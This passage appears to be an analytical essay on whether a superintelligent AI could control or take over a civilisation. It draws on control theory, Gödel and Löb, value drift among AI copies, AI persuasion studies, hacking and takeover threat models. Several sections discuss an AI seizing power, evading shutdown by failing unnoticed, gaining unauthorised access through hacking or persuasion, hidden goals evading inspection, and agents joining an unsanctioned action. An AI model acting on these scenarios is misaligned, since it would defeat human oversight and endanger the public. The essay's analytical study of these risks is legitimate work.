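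Hiding information is another defence. A rival laboratory could encrypt its messages, move its computers or feed false data to the AI's sensors. In a fast-changing system, the laboratory would not have to hide everything, because a controller facing fivefold growth can fail if it loses just 5% of its measurements.

Even a perfect understanding of an opponent may not be enough to predict its random choices. Say a rival project moves to one of 100 sites every night, choosing each time with a fair 100-sided die, and the AI can inspect one site a night. Each night, a superintelligence would have the same 1% chance of finding the project as anyone else. If the project takes 30 nights, the AI has a 26% chance of finding it before it finishes. Over a year, the chance rises to about 97%, so random hiding works better for short projects than for long ones. The AI could avoid guessing by inspecting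 all 100 sites or cutting off their electricity.

A controller doesn't need to predict a choice if it can see the choice and respond before it takes effect. Researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot that always wins at rock-paper-scissors this way. A high-speed camera watches the human's hand, and the robot forms the winning shape within milliseconds, so choosing at random doesn't help the human.

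### A few variables or all of them

A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees without tracking a single air molecule. Control is much cheaper when the controller cares about only a few quantities, and the data-rate theorem shows this clearly. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over SNR Constrained Channels*, give the version for systems with several variables, which they credit to Nair and Evans:

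R > log₂(λ₁) + log₂(λ₂) + … bits per step.

The sum includes every independent pattern of error that grows by itself, but not errors that die out. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when the link is noisy, each growing pattern needs its own reliable stream of messages.

If errors double every day, controlling five independent quantities takes just over five bits of data a day. Controlling 100 quantities for each of eight billion people takes 160 billion times as much, or about 100 gigabytes a day, which an ordinary home broadband connection could carry. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a planning AI. But it gives the minimum for a controller that already has a perfect model and knows exactly what to measure. A real planner would need far more data to find the few bits that matter.

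The other requirements also grow with the number of variables. A planning AI needs a sensor or an honest report for each quantity it controls, and a way to change it. The quantities also affect one another, so a correction to flour deliveries may disturb the supply of lorries for medicine. A guarding AI can ignore nearly all of these quantities, because it only has to keep rival projects below a dangerous level of capability and doesn't have to hold anything at an exact value. It can also use blunt actions that require little information, which a planning AI cannot rely on to feed a city. For example, a guarding AI can cut the power to a data centre without knowing what the computers inside are doing.

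A guarding AI has the harder task in other respects. Its opponents will hide, randomise and try to act faster than it can, while most bakers have no reason to resist getting the right amount of flour. The guard's mistakes may also be irreversible, since a rival it overlooks could become too strong to stop, whereas a planner can quickly correct a bad flour order. If rivals learned to build dangerous systems with a few ordinary computers, the guard would have to watch millions of buildings instead of a few hundred large data centres.

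A planning AI could reduce the number of errors it has to track by letting people correct some of them. For example, a baker who notices she is out of flour and orders more keeps that error from growing, so the AI doesn't have to track it. If the AI took over her ordering, it would also have to catch her mistakes.

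## Could a single AI remain one agent with one set of aims?

An AI that ran a civilisation would need an enormous number of machines to measure things, give orders and carry them out, even if it left some decisions to people. Many of these machines would have to make their own decisions, because signals take time to travel and one computer could not attend to every power station, hospital and rival laboratory at once. The AI would then rely on its parts as a government relies on its ministries, and those parts might develop different aims.

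Whether an AI remains one agent is a separate question from whether its aims stay the same. A country can split in a civil war even when both sides claim to defend the same constitution, and a person who converts to another religion is still one person. A singleton needs only enough unity to stay in charge. Lock-in is a stronger condition, and *What is lock-in?* cites a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in if an AI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

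### How copies could drift apart

An AI company can copy a trained model exactly and run thousands of copies at once. But the copies start to differ as soon as they begin work. One in Osaka learns that a port has closed, and one in Leeds learns that a hospital is short of blood. This sort of difference is fairly easy to repair, because the copies can tell each other what they have learned. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two ideal reasoners start with the same probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal. Exact copies start with the same probabilities, which people rarely do.

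Specialised work creates larger differences. Suppose designers train one system to maximise flour deliveries and another to maximise medicine deliveries. When lorries are scarce, both will claim the same lorry, and each may exaggerate its need, as Soviet factory managers did. Training both to serve the whole city would remove the conflict in principle, but somebody would then have to define and measure what is good for the city.

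Even identical aims can conflict if they refer to the agent that holds them. If two exact copies of an AI each want "this computer" to keep running, each means its own computer, and they will compete for electricity when it runs short. If both want a hospital to keep running, they can agree on which copy to switch off.

### Why a singleton might fall apart

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 Palladium essay, argues that no agent could rule the world and remain unified. It warns that an AI's eastern and western data centres could end up in "some kind of armed disagreement".

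The essay argues that the concepts an agent uses to state its aims can become ambiguous as the world changes. Americans in the eighteenth century, it says, had a clear idea of liberty, but the success of that idea changed the country so much that the meaning of liberty is now ambiguous. An AI could change the world far faster. People cope by letting their values shift and seeing which new ones survive, but an AI that did the same would not keep its original aims.

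This is a serious problem for an AI with broad aims. If its job was to protect people, it might have to decide whether a computer simulation of somebody's brain counts as a person, a question its designers may not have answered. But an unclear concept splits an agent only if different parts reach different answers. A supreme court keeps a country's judges roughly in line even when the law is vague, and a central AI could issue rulings to its copies in the same way. Together they could remain one agent even if their shared aims drifted far from the original ones.

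The essay then argues that specialised parts acquire rival interests, as military branches, intelligence agencies and powerful cities do. Disagreements about strategy can have the same effect. A civilisation might be unsure whether to build its future on heavy industry or on something more like ecology, and it may have to build both to find out. The two would then compete for space and resources. The essay holds that the parts' practical incentives would be irreconcilable even if they agreed on ultimate values.

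That goes too far, because human officials pursue their organisation's goals but also protect their own careers and budgets. A machine has such interests only if its training or situation produces them. If the flour and medicine systems had the same aim for the city, their only conflict would be over where the lorry would do the most good, and better information could settle that. The essay's claim is much stronger if each part is trained on its own measure of success, which may be the easiest way to train them.

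Finally, the essay argues that minds and states stay unified mainly while they face resistance from outside. A singleton would have no serious enemy, so its factions would compete for power, and any war between them would destroy values that did not help to win it. The essay concludes that "taking over the world is fatal." The breakup of the alliance that won the Second World War, soon after its victory, is weak evidence about copies of one system, because the allies had different governments and aims before they joined.

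The human body is a better comparison in some ways. Its tens of trillions of cells work together even when no predator is near. They are nearly identical genetically, and most cannot leave lasting descendants by multiplying independently. This cooperation sometimes fails, as in cancer. The body's unity also serves survival and reproduction, and the essay accepts that values of that kind can be fairly stable. An AI would have to stay unified around aims its designers chose, and there is no good precedent for that in nature.

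### What Gödel and Löb proved

The essay also argues from mathematics that no consistent system of calculation seems able to model all its own consequences, which it calls "suggestive" of a fundamental limit on stable rational agency. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky did much of his work, spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their values. The essay cites the institute's lack of success as further evidence.

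The theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied consistent systems that can express basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. He showed that every such system leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, and that none can prove its own consistency. Martin Löb proved a related result in 1955. For any statement P,

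if a system proves "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", then it also proves P.

Gödel's result about consistency follows when P is "0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would prove that "0 = 1" has no proof. It would therefore prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", since an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent.

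This creates a difficulty for an AI building a successor. Suppose the AI lets the successor take any action that the successor can prove is safe. To approve this rule with certainty, the AI has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same formal system, Löb's theorem implies that the AI can show this for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The AI would then have to check every action itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. It could vouch for a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

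The theorems allow a system to be consistent without being able to prove it, and a program to contain a complete description of its own code. Alan Turing's halting theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, but not proofs about particular programs. In 2009 a team in Australia used a computer to check a proof that seL4, an operating system core of roughly 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification.

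An AI could also rely on something weaker than proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Over time, a reasoner that uses it comes to trust its own future probabilities. The method is far too slow for practical use, but it shows that the theorems don't rule out every kind of reasoned self-trust.

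Löb's theorem can even help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where two programs can prove each other's cooperation, despite the doubts raised in the Palladium essay about whether two AIs could do so. Each program can read the other's code and follows the rule "cooperate if there is a proof that the other will cooperate". Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so P will be true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it proves P, and both programs cooperate.

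The result applies to simple programs with plenty of time to search for proofs. It doesn't show whether a vast AI could read and understand another one's code. But neither Gödel's theorems nor Löb's theorem implies that an AI's data centres will come into conflict with each other. Researchers' failure to find a design that provably keeps its values is better evidence that the problem is hard, but they are a small group and could easily have missed a solution.

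### Can an AI keep track of its own side effects?

Systems theorist Forrest Landry and his mentee Remmelt Ellen argue that an AI's physical parts would undermine its aims. Ellen's *The Control Problem* (2023) credits Landry with the technical reasoning. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (Petillo, 2024) states the argument most clearly, in nine steps, but does not endorse it.

The first steps are fairly uncontroversial. No AI can sense, model and control everything, so its repairs, upgrades and copying will have some effects it did not foresee. By chance, a few of these effects will make some parts better at lasting or spreading, and natural selection will favour those parts over ones that serve the AI's original aims. The crucial fifth step is the claim that preventing this takes more control than any system could have. If so, aims that help the parts last or spread will gradually replace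 the original ones. Landry and Ellen conclude that the machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, because they thrive in conditions that would kill living things. The original aims could be lost even if that conclusion is wrong.

This can happen without any intent. Some banks, for example, still run decades-old programs, partly because so many other systems depend on them that replacing them is risky. Similarly, a part of an AI that happened to attract more maintenance or more copies of itself would become more common, whatever its designers had wanted.

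Ellen gives several reasons why the AI could not catch all such changes. Working out the effects of one circuit takes many circuits, and the monitoring circuits have side effects of their own. Checking also takes time, and an effect may spread before the check is finished. Errors are also harder to define at higher levels, since a changed bit in a stored file is plainly wrong but it is much less clear what would count as an error across a whole automated economy.

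Whether the monitoring gets out of hand depends on how much each monitor can cover. If it takes ten monitors to watch one part, those ten need a hundred more, and the numbers grow without limit. But if one monitor can watch ten parts, and another monitor can watch ten of those, the total extra machinery is only

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9,

or about 11%. Ellen's argument is convincing against an AI that tried to track every microscopic effect of its hardware. Most of those effects die out or make no difference, and an AI that watched only for dangerous ones might need far fewer monitors. It would have to know which ones were dangerous, though, and it could be wrong.

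Here too, either selection or correction can prevail. Suppose one part in a million has a harmful change that makes it spread 1% faster each month than ordinary parts. If nobody removes the changed parts, they will be as common as the ordinary ones after about 116 years. If inspectors remove 2% of the changed parts each month, their share shrinks by about 1% a month. Even if one ordinary part in a million acquires the change every month, the changed parts level off at about one in 10,000.

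Landry and Ellen could reply that inspection also selects for changes that inspectors cannot see. Ellen makes a similar point about efforts to find hidden goals inside AI models, arguing that goals that escape detection are left to grow. If the rate of removal fell from 2% to zero for just one kind of change, that kind would spread. The AI would have to keep improving its inspections, and it might reduce variation by letting only a few secure factories produce new parts.

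In the comments on Petillo's summary, one reader doubted that small errors must build up until the whole system fails, because engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and use backups so that errors cancel out. Another thought the argument described an "incompetent superintelligence" that put too little effort into watching for these problems. Petillo replied that the superintelligence would not be competent enough, but only because the task is impossible for anyone.

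A defender of the argument pointed to the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in January 2024, after two fatal crashes had already led to closer scrutiny. This shows that serious errors can get past strict controls. But regulators grounded similar aircraft and airlines inspected them, so the case also shows people correcting an error before it built up into something worse.

On another forum, a reader of *The Control Problem* argued that a singleton with good values would notice the danger and design a successor with enough error correction that it would be corrupted "approximately 0 times until heat death". Ellen answered that this gives error-correcting codes a "magical quality", since they protect stored bits but not the AI's effects on the world. Ellen is right about the codes, but the AI could use other safeguards. Another reader thought the argument showed at most that the problem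 might be unsolvable in practice, and suggested that superhuman robustness could make failures too rare to expect even over geological timescales.

Nobody has published a proof of the fifth step that other researchers can readily check. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a project led by Ellen, acknowledged that no theorem in mathematical notation yet existed. Landry had written out his reasoning in a mixture of computer programs and specialised language. Anders Sandberg, who spent hours discussing it with him, proposed starting with a toy model made of simple functions that differ in complexity and in how thoroughly they mix up information. The programme for the 2025 *Limits to Control Workshop* listed a talk by Sandberg on the known theoretical limits and whether any of them "actually tell us anything".

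### Copying, error correction and stored values

The opposing case is that digital minds could be far more stable than any human institution. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly. They think AI-run institutions could then pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

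Part of the case that an AI could keep the same aims rests on data storage. A government could keep copies of a file in a thousand places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. It could also check each copy against a short digital fingerprint of the original. If the fingerprint is 256 bits long, a randomly damaged copy has about a one in 10^77 chance of matching it. A computer can load exactly the same file after a million years, while each generation of people has to learn its values from the last.

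The meaning of a perfectly preserved text can still change, as the Palladium essay's example of liberty shows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing whole minds, such as detailed computer emulations of human brains, that could judge cases the original text did not cover. An institution could also replace long-running AI systems with fresh copies of the original before experience changed their aims much.

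A stored mind woken after a thousand years would need a long briefing before it could judge an unfamiliar dispute, and the briefing would probably come from the system whose conduct was in question. A dishonest or mistaken system could get the answer it wanted by choosing what to include. The stored mind's values might also change as it learned. Resetting it after each case would stop these changes from building up, but it would then need a new briefing for every case.

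Copies can also check one another's decisions. If each of three copies makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the others, a majority vote is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

With p = 1%, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. With p = 60%, it is wrong about 65% of the time, so voting makes errors more likely. Sandberg described this kind of threshold on a Future of Life Institute podcast. He said that people can combine unreliable processes into a much more reliable one if the error rate is low enough, and he thought something similar might happen with AI.

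The formula depends on the copies making mistakes independently, which exact copies are unlikely to do. If a flaw in the original makes every copy misjudge the same 1% of cases, a vote among a million copies will be no more accurate than one copy's judgment. Different models might catch more of one another's mistakes, though they also share many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

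In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky had earlier called lock-in a weak point in his case that this century could be the most important in history. He described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no detailed technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since given much more detail, but they claim only that lock-in is feasible. They don't show that the first powerful AI would have these safeguards, or that its builders would have chosen aims worth preserving.

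### Do copies of one model cooperate?

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether copies of a language model could agree on a convention without a leader. In the main version, 24 copies met in random pairs, and each chose a name from the same list. They gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own recent meetings, but the whole population settled on one name. The researchers then added copies that always chose the same alternative name. Once there were enough of these, the rest switched to it, and in some cases a small minority was enough.

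Agreement was easy because no copy had any reason to prefer one name. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes gave copies of a model separate interests. A copy could give up some of its resources, and another copy would receive twice that amount. The copies all did well if they were all generous, but each could gain by keeping its own resources. The most successful copies survived into the next generation, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Being identical was evidently not enough to make the copies cooperate. Populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over time, but populations of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not, and separate runs with the same model also turned out differently.

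Copies may also influence one another in ways that are hard to inspect. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect did not appear when the two models had different origins. An AI whose copies trained on one another's work might therefore keep a single set of aims while those aims changed, and inspectors who read the training data might see nothing wrong.

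These experiments used models that are now old, and most were short games. A better test would give copies of a current model different jobs for several months, let them keep learning, and then make them share a limited budget. Agents have already acted together in larger groups. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined one unsanctioned action.

### How much disagreement can a singleton survive?

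A singleton could tolerate a lot of disagreement among its parts. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent one might deliberately increase its internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. It could do this with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the most successful. A conflict between the flour and medicine systems would threaten it no more than a conflict between two ministries threatens a state. It would stop being a singleton only if some part, or an alliance of parts, could successfully defy the centre.

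The Palladium essay argues that the centre probably could not prevent this forever. A superintelligent dictator would either lose track of what was happening as the system adapted to evade him, or take so much of the conflict into his own mind that he could no longer think coherently. The second danger seems avoidable, because a ruler does not have to settle every dispute personally. The AI could reduce the first by dividing power so that no single part controlled the weapons, the factories and the electricity.

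Dividing power works best if the parts are unlikely to rebel together. Suppose a rebellion needs all five of an AI's main systems, and each has a 1% chance of turning against the centre during a century. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five rebel in the same century is one in ten billion. If the five are copies and a single flaw or argument would turn them all, the chance is close to 1%. Building the five from different models would make a joint rebellion less likely, but it would also make them more likely to have different aims from the start.

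## How much power would a superhuman but fallible AI have?

Even an AI that remained unified would make mistakes, because it could not collect every fact or foresee every event. Its power would depend on how far it could exceed humans at the tasks that matter, whether that margin was enough to win a conflict, and whether it was enough to govern well. The AI's lack of omniscience does not by itself answer any of these questions.

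How far an AI could outperform humans varies greatly from task to task. AI Impacts points out that at tic-tac-toe, a superintelligence could do no better than a child who has learned to force a draw, while at chess, computers have been ahead of the best humans since 1997. Chess programs are still fallible. They lose to one another, and nobody knows what perfect play looks like, but a human champion has practically no chance against a good one. Winning a conflict also doesn't show that the winner can govern. In 2003 American-led forces captured Baghdad in about three weeks and then failed for years to restore order in Iraq.

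### Does intelligence matter less for long-term plans?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that a superhuman AI would have its largest advantage in short-term work, meaning work that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A strategy for a company or a country is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until somebody has carried it out. They expect intelligence to help less as the time horizon grows, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

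They also think that stories about an AI takeover often pit the AI against people as they are now, when it would face people with powerful short-term AI systems of their own. For example, a firm run entirely by AI might compete with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. If AI is mainly useful for engineering, both firms have that advantage, and replacing the chief executive with an AI adds little. The human can also follow many plans that only an AI could have devised, since checking a solution is usually easier than finding it.

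Some plans may have no short explanation. A chess program might sacrifice its queen because it has a good answer to each of a vast number of possible replies, and the only full justification is the whole list. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in a world with so much chance, or that a company's board would follow one blindly. One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one such strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman's argument has to rule out all of them.

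As evidence, they cite Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish men's cognitive scores on army entrance tests. The scores are in standard deviations above the average, so a score of 1 is higher than about 84% of the others.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
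| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

The heads of the largest companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the average.

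AI Impacts offers another explanation, which is that chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence. Few people have a great deal of both, so companies accept less of one to get more of the other. An AI's designers might not face that trade-off. AI Impacts also argues that long-term decisions can still require great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find and apply. On this view, each extra bit of intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows, so the AI's advantage over people with AI tools is smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

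The table gives this criticism some support. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, so intelligence may help more when the decisions are bigger, though large companies may simply attract cleverer applicants. All the scores also fall within a narrow human range, so they are weak evidence about a machine that thinks a hundred times as fast. Chess supports the criticism too, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote. Teams of a human and a program used to beat programs playing alone, until the programs became so strong that the human probably had nothing to add.

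Their essay also gives a reason why long-term planning is hard to train. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action can lead to a dead end, most attempts teach it nothing. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, 37% of 100-step attempts reach the end, but only about one in 23,000 attempts with 1,000 steps. Companies have since used this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, to build agents that can work on software for hours without help. The obstacle is still serious for a twenty-year strategy, because nobody can go back and try it again.

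### What else does power require?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) asks how much being smarter helps when something else is in short supply. He gives the example of an air force with more pilots than planes, which gains little by hiring another pilot. An AI might have to wait for cells to grow or people to reply. It might lack data, as particle physicists do when they cannot choose between theories without a bigger accelerator. It might also be limited by chaotic systems, which are hard to predict, and by human laws and habits, and it could not break the laws of physics.

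Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two of thinking and eight of experiments and trials. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast saves just under two years. But it might also invent a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. If such inventions cut the eight years to three, they would save another five years. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, so the limits may slow the growth of its power without keeping it small.

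He is less confident about an AI running an economy. He is "somewhat skeptical" that an AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and thinks governments should not hand economic policy over to one even if it could. But he notes that several East Asian countries grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century because their planners pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports. He thinks it plausible that AI finance ministers and central bankers could do as well or better.

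Inventions can also replace local knowledge. To treat malaria, a health service has to reach each patient every time they fall ill. With a vaccine that works after one dose, it would have to reach each person only once. A genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes might take just a few central actions. An AI that found more inventions like these could change the lives of millions of people while knowing very little about any of them.

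In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but tools and accumulated knowledge have given them far more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people using it.

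On this view, people can let AI become very capable and still limit its power. They can give each system access only to what it needs for its job, audit its work, and set it to stop automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage such precautions, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business.

That is plausible for mistakes that cost a company money straight away, but less reassuring about a system that works well for ten years while its owners gradually stop checking it. An AI could also gain access nobody meant to give it, by breaking into computers or persuading somebody to help. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded.

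They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the best possible performance in both areas. The AI victory in the 2026 Metaculus Cup counts somewhat against the forecasting prediction, although winning one tournament doesn't show a large advantage over a good human team.

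### Could a fallible AI still win?

A reader of Heninger and Johnson's post on chaos replied that an AI could be far above humans without being omniscient. The reader wrote that it will eventually be possible to build an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people who cooperate, think at 100 times human speed and control trillions of robot bodies. Such an AI would do about 125,000 times as much thinking as everybody now alive, even if no single mind in it were cleverer than a clever human.

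The word "eventually" is important because of the energy required. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so 10 trillion of them would use roughly ten times as much energy as humanity does today. If running them 100 times as fast took 100 times as much energy, they would use about a thousand times as much as humanity does. But a much smaller version would still be formidable. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at the higher speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people.

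Another reader argued that even clever people have limited influence largely because others of similar intelligence can stop them. If so, human history is weak evidence about what an AI could do once nobody else was close to its level. This argument matters less if people have strong AI systems on their own side, as Barak and Edelman expect.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that a superhuman AI would have great power in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that it can be easier to predict who will win a conflict than how. Someone playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but can be confident of losing. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed what Spanish guns could do before seeing them.

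The chess comparison shows that humans could lose even if nobody can describe the winning plan in advance. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and the program has practised on the same board millions of times. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the weapons, factories and power stations. The Spanish conquistadors relied on tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. An AI might find allies and unfamiliar weapons too, but it would need opportunities as well as intelligence.

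### Small advantages in many contests

An AI may not need a large margin if it competes many times. Suppose it takes part in 101 contests, such as bids for contracts or local elections in which it backs a candidate, and has a 60% chance of winning each. If the contests are independent, its chance of winning the majority is

P(at least 51 wins) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k), for k from 51 to 101,

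where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k contests the AI wins. The answer is about 98%. With a 55% chance in each contest it would be about 84%, and with a 51% chance only about 58%. An advantage that is barely noticeable in one contest can therefore be nearly decisive over a hundred.

The result is much weaker if the contests all depend on a common factor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public trusts AI. If it does, the AI has a 75% chance of winning each contest, and if it doesn't, a 45% chance. The average is still 60%, but the chance of winning the majority falls from 98% to about 58%. Opponents can also learn from early defeats, copy the AI's methods or refuse to compete, so the AI may be less likely to win later contests.

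The AI's chance of success also depends on how many times it has to win. If it must win ten contests in a row, because people will switch it off the first time it loses, a 60% chance in each gives it only a 0.6% chance overall. If it needs just one success in ten independent attempts, a 10% chance in each gives it a 65% chance overall. So an AI that can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing is dangerous even if it isn't very reliable.

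### How good are AI persuaders?

Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would help much with manipulation, since a clever adult still struggles to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on AI persuasion of adults, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

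The AI's average effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.9 points larger than that of professional canvassers, 5.6 points larger than that of the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win £1,000. Most of them then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

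The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

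The AI in these experiments did well just by offering more arguments than a person had time to type. This is different from the fear that a superintelligence would simulate somebody's brain to find the perfect words, a kind of persuasion that AI Impacts argues chaos may rule out. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart.

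Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment used real money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The ratio between the two effects is uncertain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 12 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered everyone another £1, and neither effect was detectable.

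None of this directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already criticised an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. Persuading an engineer to disable a safety system would be much harder. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on each policy conversation. An AI might struggle to get that much attention from people who didn't want to talk to it.

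An AI could make up for modest, short-lived persuasive effects by talking to millions of people and returning to them before the effects fade, whereas a human debater can give full attention to only one person at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. They also note that if both sides in a campaign use the same AI, the company that controls it could tilt the result by deciding which positions it will argue for. A central AI that advised everybody would have the same power, without needing to win any arguments openly.

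### Breaking into computers

The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the persuasion experiments, also tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its 2026 results show that the length of the attacks models can complete on their own is growing quickly. Hacking suits a fallible AI because it can try many targets, often finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked, and needs to know very little about the society that uses the computers. Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass humans at hacking because it fits their definition of short-term work.

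It is harder to say how much power this would bring. Defenders can use similar models to find and repair weaknesses, and Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools could prove mathematically that far more software is secure. Tests on simulated networks often leave out defenders who would notice an intruder and cut the connection. Success in such a test is therefore weak evidence that an AI could disable a well-defended country, though a project with careless security would be more vulnerable.

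### Why limits do not make an AI safe

The obstacles to governing well may do little to prevent harm, since destroying a society takes far less knowledge than running it. An AI that would govern badly might still be able to seize power, or do great damage in the attempt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the AI that raises concerns for civilisation is the same "powerful AI" he described in his earlier essay, with all the limits he listed there.

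An AI could also do harm while trying to help. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but as Narayanan and Kapoor recount, in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. The tool based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This was a very good clue in old records, but a doctor who has prescribed the treatment no longer needs the warning.

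Researchers at the University of Michigan discovered the tool's poor performance by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes. They worked for a different organisation and had their own records. If a single AI made the predictions, kept the records and decided which studies to allow, the same mistake could last much longer and spread to every hospital at once.

A central AI could reduce this danger by keeping some hospitals on another system for comparison. It could also let independent bodies stop it, much as regulators introduced new curbs on trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have helped send share prices plunging within minutes. But these safeguards work only if the AI accepts the comparison's results and cannot prevent those bodies from stopping it.

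An AI that runs the world is not necessarily safer than many separate governments just because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 independent countries of equal size each have a 2% chance every year of adopting a disastrous policy. In an average year, a new disaster would affect 2% of the world's people, but the chance of all 50 countries making the same mistake in the same year is practically zero. If an AI ten times as reliable replaced the 50 governments, its chance of a disastrous mistake would be 0.2% a year. The average share of people affected each year would fall to 0.2%, but over a century there would be an 18% chance of a disaster that affects everybody.

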